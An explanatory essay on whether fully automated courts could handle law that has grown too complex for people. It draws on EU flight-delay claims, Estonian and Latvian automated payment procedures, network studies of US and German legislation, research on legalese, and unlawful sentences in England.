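# Fully automated courts and legal complexity beyond human lawyers and judges

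## What courts do and what full automation would mean

In a fully automated court, software makes the binding decision and no person has to approve it first. People are interested in the idea partly because the law in many countries has grown faster than anyone can read it, and partly because large language models can now draft court rulings. These models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and write in ordinary language. Some people conclude that software should take over adjudication, which means deciding a dispute or a criminal charge, with binding effect, by finding the facts and applying the law to them. Opponents reply that people have a right to a human judge, or that nobody could keep such a court in check.

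Software might do some parts of adjudication well and others badly. A small case is enough to show what those parts are.

### A claim for 250 euros

Suppose a passenger's flight from Munich to Hamburg arrives four hours late, and she asks the airline for compensation but receives none. The Justizministerkonferenz, the conference of Germany's justice ministers, has complained that airlines commonly refuse even claims that are beyond doubt, and often pay only after the passenger goes to court.

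The passenger can hand her claim to a company that sues in return for a commission, or sue by herself. Germany is testing an online procedure for money claims of up to 10,000 euros. According to the Cologne bar association, Rechtsanwaltskammer Köln (2026), the local court at Erding, near Munich Airport, takes part for air-passenger claims only. The passenger pays the court fee in advance, and if she loses, she also pays the airline's lawyer.

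Two kinds of written law now apply. The Code of Civil Procedure, which governs how the case runs, is a statute, a law that a parliament has passed. Her right to money comes from EU Regulation 261/2004. An EU regulation is a law that applies directly in every member state, but in many other places the word means the detailed rules that a ministry or agency makes under a statute. Regulation 261/2004 may change. Legal Tech Verband Deutschland's lobby-register entry, *Revision der Fluggastrechte-Verordnung (EG) Nr. 261/2004* (2026), records that the EU was still negotiating a revision in June 2026.

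The regulation sets compensation at 250 euros for flights of up to 1,500 kilometres. This is a rule because it fixes the answer in advance, so a judge has to award 250 euros even if they think it absurd for a 60-euro ticket.

Even rules need interpreting. The regulation provides compensation for cancelled flights but does not plainly extend it to late ones. In *Sturgeon v Condor* in 2009, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended it to passengers who arrive at least three hours late. In 2014 the same court ruled that a flight arrives when its doors open, in a case where the plane touched down just under three hours late and the doors opened just over three hours late. Rulings like these are precedents, which guide or bind later courts. The Court of Justice's interpretations of EU law bind every court in the EU. One German trial court need not follow another, whereas in England or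 the United States a higher court's ruling generally binds the courts below it.

The airline's best defence is that "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay and that it could not have avoided the delay even by taking all reasonable measures. This part of the regulation is a standard, so applying it requires judgment in each case. No list specifies which storms are extraordinary or which measures are reasonable, and courts settle these questions case by case. On 3 July 2026, AG Erding (2026) required an airline relying on this defence to describe the circumstances precisely and offer evidence for them. The airline must also prove that it used suitable technical means to search for the fastest replacement journey and found nothing faster. The search has to cover combinations of flights with other transport, following a 2024 ruling of the regional court at Landshut. After enough such precedents,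 parts of a standard start to work like a rule.

Then someone has to establish what happened, which is called fact-finding. The airline blames a thunderstorm, and the passenger replies that other planes took off on time. The judge reads the documents and perhaps hears a witness. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the judge decides against the side with the burden of proof, which for the storm defence is the airline. Even a program that made no errors about air-passenger law would depend on someone's account of the weather.

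Discretion is the freedom the law gives a decision-maker to choose among several lawful outcomes. The judge in this case has no discretion over the sum of money but has some over procedure, because a German judge may decide a claim this small from the written submissions alone unless a party asks for a hearing. Judges have far more discretion in criminal sentencing, where the law usually sets a range and the judge picks a point within it.

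The judgment contains an order (for example, that the airline pay 250 euros plus interest), a statement of the facts, and reasons. The reasons explain to the loser why she lost and give a higher court something to check. On appeal, the loser asks that higher court to correct the decision. Appeals from Erding go to Landshut, but in a 250-euro case the loser can appeal only if the trial judge allows it, typically because the legal question matters beyond the case. The appeal judges mainly look for legal errors and normally accept the trial judge's findings of fact.

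### Five levels of automation

Much of this work is repetitive. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, describes judges who spend hours on pleadings that run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few details, and who repeatedly write almost identical judgments. Its first author is a Brazilian federal judge. Software can take over anywhere from a little to all of this work, and it helps to separate five levels of automation.

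1. Research tool. The software finds or summarises law and documents. It might list the Court of Justice's rulings on storms. The judge does the rest.
2. Drafting assistant. The judge decides who wins, and the software turns that decision into a text for the judge to edit and sign.
3. Recommendation to a judge. The software proposes the outcome (award 250 euros), and the judge accepts or rejects it.
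4. Binding machine decision with appeal to a person. The software orders the airline to pay, and the order stands unless someone takes the case to a human judge.
5. Binding machine decision with no human appeal. The software's order is final, or the only appeal is to more software.

Research tools, drafting assistants and recommendations are all decision support, since a human judge still makes the decision. A court is automated only if it issues binding decisions made by a machine. This distinction is legal and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. If parliament dropped the requirement that a judge approve a program's recommendations, the same program would issue binding decisions. Even a very simple program can do so if the law gives its output that effect. A judge who signs every recommendation unread blurs the distinction in practice, but someone is still answerable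 for the signature.

### Frauke

Frankfurt's local court receives about 15,000 air-passenger cases a year. With IBM, it developed an electronic judgment configurator called Frauke (*Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator elektronisch*). The Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's press release *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“* (2023) describes how it works. The judge first enters the case number, picks a category such as weather, selects the wording of the order, and chooses whether to grant or dismiss the claim. The software then pulls the flight data from the passenger's claim and assembles a proposed statement of facts and reasons from stock passages. The judge can edit every passage, add others, and export the finished judgment.

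Frauke is therefore a drafting assistant. The same press release describes it as AI that assists in reaching the judgment, but this overstates its role, because the judge has already chosen the winner before the software assembles any text. Its use in German courts is also not growing. *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), a survey of court technology by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, lists Frauke as a completed project and describes it as a demonstrator from 2022. The survey also lists a pilot at Erding in which software extracts data from the claim and drafts a judgment for selected types of air-passenger case. If the draft already contains an outcome when it reaches the judge, the Erding tool is closer to making a recommendation than Frauke was.

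### Estonia's "robot judge"

The most famous automated court is probably one that Estonia never built. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the country's justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for a backlog of small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the system would analyse the documents in claims under 7,000 euros and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge.

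Three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article "misleading" and said that there had been no such project, nor even the ambition for one. The denial of the project is credible, since nobody has produced the robot judge, but the denial of any ambition is harder to accept in full. In 2020 the chief justice, Villu Kõve, had said that AI might one day resolve standard, non-discretionary matters from beginning to end, with people handling only disputes and appeals. The ministry's statement also describes a plan to automate the order for payment, a quick procedure for uncontested debts.

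In that procedure a creditor applies to the court for an order against a debtor. If the debtor stays silent, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce. If the debtor objects, the quick procedure ends and any dispute goes to ordinary court proceedings. According to the European e-Justice Portal, a single department at the Haapsalu courthouse of Pärnu County Court handles all applications and accepts them only electronically. In 2022, the ministry wrote, court officials ran the procedure with software that tracked deadlines and generated and sent the documents, which needed no signature. About half of all civil cases went through the procedure.

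As of March 2026, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) described a "semi-automated" procedure for claims of up to 8,000 euros. The computer automatically issues payment orders based on information from the parties, and creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. People still determine which court has jurisdiction and make sure documents reach the debtor. The official description does not expressly warn the parties that the initial decision is semi-automatic.

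So Estonia is close to the line between decision support and a binding machine decision with recourse to a person, and on the Oxford account it is partly over that line. But the software does little. It doesn't weigh evidence or interpret standards, and it treats silence as agreement. Our passenger could try it, but an airline that wanted to argue about thunderstorms would object, and her claim would then go to a human judge. Elsewhere in the Estonian system, the judges are human. Kaupo Kruusvee, who chairs Tallinn Administrative Court, said in June 2026 that courts do not use AI to draft decisions, according to ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims*.

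Latvia has since gone further with less publicity. *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), an announcement by Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, reports that members voted on 21 May 2026 to let courts rule automatically in simple debt cases, with no judge assessing each one. According to *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026), a report by the Latvian news site bb.lv, the system has handled debts of up to 15,000 euros since 1 July. The debtor has 30 days to pay or object. After that, the software has seven days to generate the ruling, which carries an electronic seal instead of a judge's signature. Courts had received more than 205,000 such applications in the previous year, two and a half times as many as in 2023.

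Latvia's debt procedure is an automated court in the sense used here because the machine's decision is binding, although a debtor can still reach a human judge by objecting in time. bb.lv reports that the procedure uses neural networks, but the parliament's account mentions only criteria that the law clearly defines, which ordinary if-then programming can apply.

A debt claim that looks mechanical is no longer so once the court has to ask whether the contract was fair. EU law expects courts to check consumer contracts for unfair terms, and the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026) reports a finding that Estonia's payment-order rules do not let courts comply with EU case law on this point. Meanwhile, consumer-credit cases have dropped out of the quick procedure after a change in practice. According to the Supreme Court of Estonia (2026), this accounts for a considerable part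 of the 7 per cent rise in civil cases in 2025, to 37,538.

That experience supports an objection to a proposal by Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England. In 2024 he suggested that AI might soon make "broadly mechanical decisions", such as the amount of a pension or of damages for lost earnings, and called for debate about the human rights involved. An essay from The Conversation, republished by News Arena India as *AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases* (2026), replies that somebody must first judge which cases are simple, and that a case can look routine on paper and still matter enormously to the person who brings it.

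### From complex law to automated courts

None of these systems exists because judges could not understand the law. A more ambitious argument for automated courts says that before long they will not be able to. It has three steps:

1. Law is growing past what people can understand and apply.
2. AI can handle law of that complexity.
3. So AI should decide cases.

Each step of the argument could be wrong even if the others are right. Law might be far too large for one person and still manageable for a profession that divides it up, as doctors divide up medicine. If it is too large even for the profession, AI might still fail to handle it, or might appear to succeed when nobody can check. Someone who accepts the first two steps could still prefer to use AI as a research tool that explains the law to human judges, or could want parliament to write simpler law. The case for automated courts also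 requires the premise that whoever applies the law most accurately should have the power to decide, which a person who believes in a right to a human judge will reject.

Some arguments for automation don't depend on legal complexity. It might be cheaper and faster, and it might treat like cases alike, so that two passengers on the same late plane don't get different answers from different judges. Delay is a problem in Estonia, where the average civil case takes 129 days and a substantive civil dispute in Harju District Court takes 413, according to ERR News' *Case load rises, court delays worsen in Estonia in 2025*. But there are also ways to reduce delay without automation. Estonia's chief justice, Kõve, visited Ireland and Norway and was impressed by old, worn courthouses where judges hear simple cases orally, some in as little as five minutes, and reportedly get through up to 140 in a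 day. He thought these courts often did better than Estonia's modern digital system.

The two arguments also support automating different cases first. Cost and delay are reasons to start with the 250-euro claims, where the law is mostly settled and the files are similar. Complexity is a reason to start with the disputes judges find hardest, such as a tax case that depends on hundreds of cross-referenced provisions. A mistake in such a case would do more harm, and fewer people could spot it. Success with uncontested debts in Latvia would be weak evidence that software could be trusted with these harder disputes.

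## What legal complexity is and how it is measured

Anyone who argues that law is outgrowing human understanding needs a way to measure how complex a law is. Length, the most obvious measure, is a poor one. A customs tariff can run to thousands of lines and still be easy to use, because an importer of umbrellas only has to find the line for umbrellas and read off a percentage. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution has sixteen words, no cross-references and hardly any technical terms, yet judges have disagreed about what its ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" covers. In 1989 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that states could still execute people for murders they had committed at 16 or 17. In 2005, with the amendment's wording unchanged, it held by the same margin that they could not.

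### Five kinds of complexity

The tariff is complex only because it is large, and the amendment only because its meaning is uncertain. People also call law complex because of its technical language, the number of distinctions it draws, or its interdependence, which is how much a reader must rely on other provisions to understand one.

Technical language can be completely unambiguous. The UN's list of controlled narcotics identifies fentanyl as 1-phenethyl-4-N-propionylanilinopiperidine. Most people can't understand that name, but a chemist knows exactly which molecule it refers to.

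Adding distinctions to a rule makes it take longer to learn but doesn't make it vague. The air-passenger regulation awards 250, 400 or 600 euros depending on the distance and on whether the flight stays within the EU. A flat 400 euros would be simpler, but it would overpay some passengers and underpay others. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, treats this kind of complexity as a trade-off. Finer distinctions let the law control behaviour more precisely, but they take more effort for people to learn and for courts to apply, and some people will decide not to learn them.

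Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates three kinds of uncertainty in a case, which concern the law, the facts, and how the law applies to the facts. The passenger whose flight arrived four hours late may not know whether storms can ever count as "extraordinary circumstances", whether there was a storm over Munich that day, or whether that storm was bad enough. Muchmore thinks people worry too much about legal uncertainty, given how common the other two kinds are in daily life.

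In his influential article *Legal Complexity* (Duke Law Journal, vol. 42, no. 1, 1992), the American law professor Peter Schuck called a legal system complex to the extent that it is dense, technical, differentiated and indeterminate. Dense rules are numerous and cover much of life, technical rules take expertise to understand, and indeterminate rules are so flexible that outcomes are hard to predict. A differentiated system spreads decisions over several institutions that reason in different ways. For example, the delayed passenger's claim depends on the EU's legislators, the Court of Justice, the German parliament's procedural code and a judge in Erding.

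Schuck thought that this kind of law caused social problems as well as practical ones. *Fragmented Political Structures and Fragmented Law*, an article on why some countries' laws are more complex than others', quotes his warning that law "intelligible only to experts" is likely to mystify and alienate everyone else, and perhaps make them less willing to obey it.

### Why cross-references matter more than length

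Consider an invented heating grant with five short sections.

1. A household whose income is below its limit receives 300 euros.
2. A household is everyone who shares a home, apart from lodgers.
3. Income is the yearly wages of everyone in the household.
4. The limit is 20,000 euros, plus 5,000 euros for each member of the household after the first.
5. A lodger is someone who pays at least 200 euros a month for a room.

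Each arrow below leads from a section to another that the reader needs in order to understand it.

```
           +--> 3 income --+
           |               |
1 grant ---+---------------+--> 2 household --> 5 lodger
           |               |
           +--> 4 limit ---+
```

Anna earns 18,000 euros and rents a room to Ben, who earns 12,000 euros and pays her 250 euros a month. Ben counts as a lodger, so Anna is a household of one, her limit is 20,000 euros, and she gets the grant. If parliament changes the 200 in section 5 to 300, Ben no longer counts as a lodger. The household then has two members, an income of 30,000 euros and a limit of 25,000 euros, so Anna does not get the grant. Changing this one number alters the effect of all four other sections.

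A law of five short, interdependent sections can take less than a minute to read, but someone applying section 1 has to read all five, and someone amending section 5 has to consider the other four. A tariff of 5,000 lines is much longer, but an importer only has to read the line for their goods, and changing the duty on umbrellas doesn't affect the duty on bicycles.

The number of possible links between sections grows faster than the text. Five sections allow 20 one-way links, and ten allow 90. Real statutes use a tiny fraction of the possible links. *Properties of the United States Code Citation Network* (Bommarito and Katz, 2010) mapped the citations among the 59,988 sections of the official compilation of US federal statutes. The largest connected group had 34,674 sections and 85,921 citations between them, or about two and a half per section. Roughly four in ten sections lay outside that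 group, and many of those had no links to any other section.

Those citations are very unevenly spread, and some are harder to follow than others. The section that defines tax-exempt organisations is cited by 261 others, so a change to it could affect provisions all over the Code. The section on wiretaps cites 119 others, mostly because it lists the crimes that can justify one. A reader can read that list without looking up every entry, but a citation that imports a definition, like the one in section 2 of the heating grant, is much harder to skip.

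### Scoring the US Code by the effort of learning it

In *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, Katz and Bommarito (2013) tried to combine several kinds of complexity in one score. The United States Code divides federal statutes by subject into about fifty titles, such as Title 26 on tax. They imagined a person who knows nothing about a title and has to learn its contents by reading it, and asked what would make this harder.

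One way to measure the complexity of a legal code is by its structure. Each title branches like a tree into chapters, sections, subsections and smaller elements. The reader has to visit each element and remember where it belongs, so a title with more elements takes more effort.

Then comes language. As Durusau (2013), in a blog post on *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, notes, the language score uses the number of words, their average length and their Shannon entropy. Entropy measures how varied the wording is. If *p* is the share of the text that each word makes up, the entropy is

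*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

with the sum running over all the different words. A text that repeats a single word has an entropy of 0 bits. A text that uses four words equally often has 2 bits, and one that uses eight equally often has 3. The idea is that varied wording gives the reader more new information to absorb. Katz and Bommarito removed very common words such as "the" before doing the sum.

The last component is interdependence. A reader who meets a citation has to find and read the cited provision, perhaps follow further citations, and then come back. The longest such route between two provisions had 32 steps, from a section on shipping to one on agriculture. The score uses the net flow of citations, roughly the number that lead the reader away minus the number that lead in.

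The researchers ranked the titles by averaging the three components with equal weights, a choice they acknowledged was somewhat arbitrary. Different weights can change the ranking substantially. Suppose one title ranks first for structure and language but tenth for interdependence, while another ranks third on all three. Equal weights give average ranks of 4 and 3, which makes the second title more complex. If interdependence counts for only a tenth of the score and the other two components share the rest equally, the averages are 1.9 and 3, which makes the first title more complex. The researchers also adjusted for size, for example by counting per section, so that a title would not score highly merely for being long.

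Title 42, on public health and welfare, scored highest for complexity. Outterson (2013), in *Empirical proof health law is complex*, welcomed this as evidence for the common complaint that health law is complex, since the title contains Medicare, Medicaid and the Social Security Act. But Title 42 also contains chapters on energy policy and space, so its high score doesn't show that a lawyer who only handles Medicare claims has a harder job than a tax lawyer.

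Even the simpler question of which title of the U.S. Code is longest depends on how one measures length. Bommarito gave this answer in Bommarito Consulting's *Is the Tax Code the longest Title?* (2013), after readers kept asking him whether it was the tax code.

The score has two bigger problems. Katz and Bommarito's reader is imaginary, so the ranking is a prediction about effort that nobody had checked by timing real people. The language component also ignores meaning, as they admitted, so the Eighth Amendment would look extremely simple on this scale.

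Some newer measures are meant to capture meaning. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a paper on Greek legislation, cites work by Osnabrügge and Vannoni that scores the vagueness of legal texts, and a study by Bussing and colleagues in which large language models rated the complexity of bills. The models' scores correlated meaningfully with those of experts, so the models are a promising way to rate many bills cheaply, although experts may misjudge what ordinary readers find hard.

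### Statutes as networks that change over time

*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measures how the law grows, which a ranking of titles does not. It uses yearly snapshots of all federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018, and turns each snapshot into a network. The network's points are the chapters, sections and smaller parts of the law, and its lines show which part contains which and which section cites which. Comparing the snapshots shows what legislators added, moved or deleted.

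According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Chicago-Kent Professor Measures Quantifiable Growth of Modern Law*, US federal statutes grew from 14 million to 21.2 million words (51 per cent), and German ones from 4.5 million to 7.4 million (64 per cent). Counting German laws would not reveal this growth, because the laws became much longer while their number ended only slightly higher. Germany had about 1,550 federal statutes of any substance in 1994, over 1,800 in 2005, and about 1,600 in 2018 after a deliberate clear-out.

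To find out which subjects were growing, the researchers used a program to group chapters that cite one another heavily. The program simulates a reader who follows references at random, and it groups the chapters among which that reader tends to stay. Because the method involves chance, they ran it 1,000 times for each year and linked two chapters only if they were grouped together in at least 95 per cent of the runs. They then traced each group from year to year and labelled the largest by topic.

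"Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law" concludes that the main driver of growth in both German and American federal law was the expansion of the welfare state, backed by an expansion of the tax state. "Driver" here means the subjects that gained the most text, and the study doesn't establish why legislators wrote it. The conclusion is a little selective, because financial regulation was among the fastest-growing topics along with social welfare, and environmental and immigration law also grew strongly. The twenty largest topic groups accounted for about 80 per cent of the growth in Germany but only about half in the United States.

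Statutes are also the smaller part of American federal law. Agencies write the detail in regulations, which *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) added to the count for 1998 to 2019. The table includes only references between statute sections or between regulation sections. Dividing these by the number of words shows whether the law became denser in cross-references or merely longer.

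| Federal law | Words in 1998 | Words in 2019 | References per 1,000 words, 1998 | References per 1,000 words, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 8.6 | 8.7 |

US regulations clearly became more entangled. Their text nearly doubled, while their references to one another rose by 159 per cent, from about 135,000 to 348,000. References became somewhat denser in German statutes but not in US statutes, where they grew only as fast as the text. The table is a weak basis for comparing the two countries' drafting, because the program recognised only references to particular sections in a typical format. It missed references to whole chapters or to an act by its popular name,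 which are common, especially in US regulations.

Coupette and colleagues think that the difficulty of navigating the law has grown more slowly than the number of references in it. Most sections attract few references or none, and new references tend to point to sections that are already cited often. A lawyer who is repeatedly sent to the same definition only has to learn it once.

### Nearly three years of reading

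At 250 words a minute, reading all 84.3 million words of US federal regulations would take 5,620 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Reading the 1998 regulations would have taken about a year and a half. The regulations grow by a net of around 1.9 million words a year, which adds more than three weeks of full-time reading. Keeping up takes longer than that because legislators and agencies also replace old text with new.

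These reading times are optimistic because they assume that the reader gets through technical law at the speed of ordinary prose and never looks up a reference. They also vary a lot between countries. Germany's federal statutes and regulations together would take about 870 hours to read, or roughly five months full-time. *CompLex* (Vivo, Katz and Ruhl, 2024) cites an estimate of perhaps 50 million words of law in force in the United Kingdom, which would take about 3,300 hours, although nobody knows the exact word count.

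The time it would take to read the law conveys its size and shows that no one person could know all of it. But reading time is a poor measure of whether the law has become unmanageable, because lawyers specialise, and one who works on aviation safety can ignore the rules on cheese.

For *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (2025), Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues assembled the text of the Code from 1926 to 2023, using a language model to repair errors in scans of old printed volumes. They found that the Code grew steadily and that references between its titles became denser. By 2023 the titles with the most words were public health and welfare, tax, the armed forces and conservation. Public health and welfare was insignificant in the early editions but is now one of the titles with the most links to others.

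One of their measures, the entropy of the Code's wording as a share of the maximum its vocabulary allows, has instead been falling. They read this as a sign that legal language is becoming more standardised. Part of the fall may come from the Code's growing length, because longer texts contain more rare words, which raise the maximum possible entropy faster than the actual entropy. Still, the Code can grow in size and interdependence while its wording gets more repetitive, and a single complexity score would hide this.

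### What the measures leave out

The most serious omission from measures based on legislative text is case law. A program that counted the words and references in Regulation 261/2004 would miss the three-hour rule for flight delay compensation, which comes from *Sturgeon v Condor*. Precedents add text, but they also settle what vague phrases mean. Leaving them out makes some law look simpler than it is and other law look more uncertain.

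The American studies also leave out state and local law. Katz told Chicago-Kent that covering fifty states would be a gargantuan project. The omission distorts the comparison with Germany, because criminal law is mostly federal there but mostly state law in the United States. An American who opens a restaurant has to deal with federal, state and city rules, and a count of federal law doesn't measure how those rules interact.

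The measures also don't reflect how often people use a provision. Title 4 of the US Code, which deals with the flag, the seal and the seat of government, grew by a larger percentage than any other title between 1994 and 2018, but this probably harmed few people. A confusing sentence in a benefits form that millions of people fill in does far more harm, but it counts as only one sentence.

Ruhl and Katz (2015), in *Measuring, Monitoring, and Managing Legal Complexity*, point out that people who call the US tax code too complex are claiming both that it is complex and that it is more complex than it should be. The first claim requires a definition and a measurement of complexity, and the second also requires some idea of the right amount. They found no agreed standard for either claim.

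One possible measure of a law's complexity is the time and money people spend complying with it. Americans spent 6.1 billion hours and 168 billion dollars complying with the tax code in 2012. The code had nearly 4 million words, which one person could read in about seven weeks, so most of the burden came from applying it and very little from its length. People in Greece reportedly spent little time and money on tax compliance, but as Ruhl and Katz point out, this doesn't prove that Greek tax law was simple. Many Greeks may not have complied. Ruhl and Katz also consider the complexity of tax software, since its makers have to include the whole code and have a commercial reason to keep the software no more complicated than necessary.

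They regard all of these as symptoms, which show that there is a problem but not what causes it. Congress can't tell from a figure for compliance costs which provisions to change or what it would lose by changing them. For example, the heating grant would be simpler without its rule about lodgers, but Anna could then lose her 300 euros because of a lodger's wages.

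## When law becomes too complex for people to understand

"Too complex to understand" can mean four things, each worse than the one before:

1. No person can know all the law.
2. Ordinary people cannot find out their own duties.
3. Specialists cannot reliably apply the law of their own field.
4. Nobody can check an answer about the law, even with an explanation in front of them.

The argument for automated courts requires more than a body of law too large for any one person to understand. If specialists can reliably apply their own part of the law, judges can carry on as they are, however large the whole becomes.

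### Nobody knows all the law

No person could know all the law of a large modern country, since US federal regulations alone would take nearly three years to read.

It may not matter that no one person understands all of the law. Airliners fly even though no one person knows how to build every part of them. A legal system can work in the same way, as long as each question reaches someone who can answer it.

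This objection from specialisation is a good answer to people who worry only about the size of the law. But it assumes that ordinary people can learn what the law requires of them, by reading it or by asking someone they can afford, and that specialists usually get the law right.

### Finding out one's own duties

Courts don't generally accept ignorance of the law as an excuse, which is fair only if people could have found out what the law was. In *McBoyle v United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court held that a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles did not cover a stolen aeroplane. The Court said that criminal law should give fair warning "in language that the common world will understand".

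People know that burglary is illegal without reading a statute, but income tax law is harder to understand. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), a report to the Senate by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, estimated that half of the returns people prepared themselves contained errors that changed the tax or the refund. The estimate came from audits of a sample of returns from 2006 to 2009. Some of those people were presumably careless or dishonest, so the errors don't show that half of them misunderstood the law. But in 2011 about 41 per cent of people who filed the simplest form, the 1040EZ, paid somebody to prepare it.

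Part of the difficulty is how lawyers write. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) analysed about 10 million words of text to find how contracts differ from other writing. According to MIT News' *Objection*, the comparison texts included film scripts, newspaper articles and academic papers. Contracts had far more uncommon words, passive verbs, capital letters and clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses.

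A centre-embedded clause interrupts the sentence that contains it, as in this invented example: "A tenant who keeps a pet, which means any animal other than a fish that lives in the flat for more than seven days, must pay a deposit." The reader has to remember the subject, "a tenant", while reading the definition of "pet". A drafter could instead write "A tenant who keeps a pet must pay a deposit" and define "pet" in the next sentence.

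The researchers then ran two experiments in which a total of 184 people read contract excerpts, either in legalese or in a version that dropped these features but kept the meaning. People, including experienced readers, understood and remembered less of the legalese. Centre-embedding caused the most difficulty. Replacing words such as "lessee" with common ones such as "tenant" also helped, but changing passive verbs and capital letters made no difference. Rewording helped even though the legal concepts stayed the same, which suggests that specialised concepts were not the only source of difficulty.

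Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* describes a 2023 follow-up study in which the team gave similar texts to 105 American lawyers. Gizmodo reports that the lawyers scored 45 per cent on recalling legalese and just over 50 per cent on recalling the plain version, while non-lawyers scored 38 per cent on legalese. The lawyers' gain from plain wording was almost as large as their lead over non-lawyers on legalese. A second group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as enforceable as those in legalese. A specialist in contract drafting argues in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that flaws in the study's design make it misleading.

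A more basic limit of the experiments is that participants only had to read a short excerpt. Drafting style is a large part of what makes a legal passage hard to read, but reading is only part of finding out one's duties. Someone with a real legal problem must also find the right provisions, follow their cross-references, and check whether a court has changed what they mean. For example, even a very clear version of the EU's air-passenger regulation would not contain the three-hour rule from *Sturgeon*.

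### Fuller's argument that unusable law is not law

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules people are completely unable to learn or follow are not law at all, rather than merely bad law.

Lon Fuller told a story about an inept king called Rex, who finds eight ways to fail to make law. Rex decides each case without any rules. He keeps his rules secret, or makes them after the event. He writes rules that nobody can understand, that contradict one another, or that demand the impossible. He changes them so often that nobody can plan around them, and his officials don't apply the rules he announced.

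The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. Law is the attempt to govern people's conduct by rules.
2. A rule can govern people's conduct only if they can find it, understand it and obey it, and if officials then judge them by it.
3. So a system that fails completely in any of these respects isn't governing by rules, and is not a legal system.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to calling these requirements a morality. He pointed out that poisoning also has principles a competent poisoner should follow, and nobody thinks they make poisoning more moral. A tyrant could publish clear, consistent and very cruel laws. Hart's objection seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't refute the second step, because even a tyrant cannot guide people with rules they are unable to learn.

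The word "completely" limits Fuller's argument. No tax code is as bad as Rex's rules, and Fuller accepted that every real system falls short to some degree. He also recognised that people often obey laws they have never read by copying better-informed people. So his argument doesn't prove that the US tax code isn't law, but it does explain what people lose as law becomes harder to use. A rule that nobody can learn in advance doesn't help anyone behave well, but officials can still use it to punish people afterwards.

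### Do specialists get their own field right?

Even criminal court judges, who pass sentences all the time, can get sentencing law wrong. *The Sentencing Code* (2018), a report by the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, cites an analysis of 262 cases that reached the Court of Appeal in 2012. In 95 of them, or 36 per cent, the sentence was of a kind that the law did not allow, rather than merely too harsh or too lenient.

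The Law Commission blamed the state of the legislation. Its compilation of the sentencing law in force in August 2015 ran to more than 1,300 pages and drew on acts as varied as the Justices of the Peace Act 1361 and the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Parliament had passed at least 14 major acts on the subject since 1991. Some changes applied according to the date of the offence, and others according to the date of conviction or the start of proceedings, so a judge dealing with an old crime might have to work out which of several versions applied. The Commission's *Summary of Sentencing Report* (2025) quotes Judge Andrew Goymer, who, speaking for the circuit judges, called sentencing law before the reform "a disgrace to our jurisprudence".

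The Commission describes the cases behind the 36 per cent figure as randomly selected, but its own footnote shows that they came from a consecutive run of appeal numbers. Kingsley Napley's *A welcome gift* (2015), a law firm's commentary, explains that the sentencing expert Robert Banks examined 400 appeals, of which 262 were against sentence. More importantly, the cases were all appeals, and people appeal when they think something has gone wrong, so the share of unlawful sentences among all sentences was probably much lower. The Court of Appeal heard 1,183 appeals against sentence in 2016–17, while courts deal with about 1.2 million offenders a year.

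Some unlawful sentences also escape notice. In *R v Maxwell* in 2017, the defence complained only that the sentence was too long, and the court's own lawyers found a large number of other errors. Lord Justice Treacy, who then chaired the Sentencing Council, said such problems were not untypical. He attributed them to complex legislation combined with pressure on the courts' resources, and it is impossible to tell from Banks's count how much each contributed.

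Parliament enacted the Commission's proposed code as the Sentencing Act 2020. The Act puts the law of sentencing procedure in one place and generally applies the current version to everyone convicted after the Act came into force, whenever they committed the crime. Exceptions ensure, for example, that nobody faces a higher maximum penalty than the one that existed when they committed the offence.

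Judges still pass unlawful sentences. In *R v Hayden Walker* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered a seven-year sentence for an assault with a five-year maximum. The judge had imposed an "extended sentence" of four years in custody plus a three-year extension under supervision. A single provision of the Code limits the total to the maximum for the offence. The judge missed this, and so did the prosecutor, who had hurriedly joined by video link in the middle of another trial.

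Walker's new barrister, a King's Counsel, saw that the sentence was unlawful and proposed three years in custody plus two of supervision. That would also have been unlawful, because Walker had no previous conviction of the kind the Code lists, and without one an extended sentence requires a custodial term of at least four years. The court settled on four years in custody plus one of supervision.

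Haste explains the prosecutor's mistake better than complexity does, since the rule is short and applying it means comparing two numbers. The barrister's mistake is better evidence of complexity, because he corrected the sentence to satisfy one section and, in doing so, violated the section before it.

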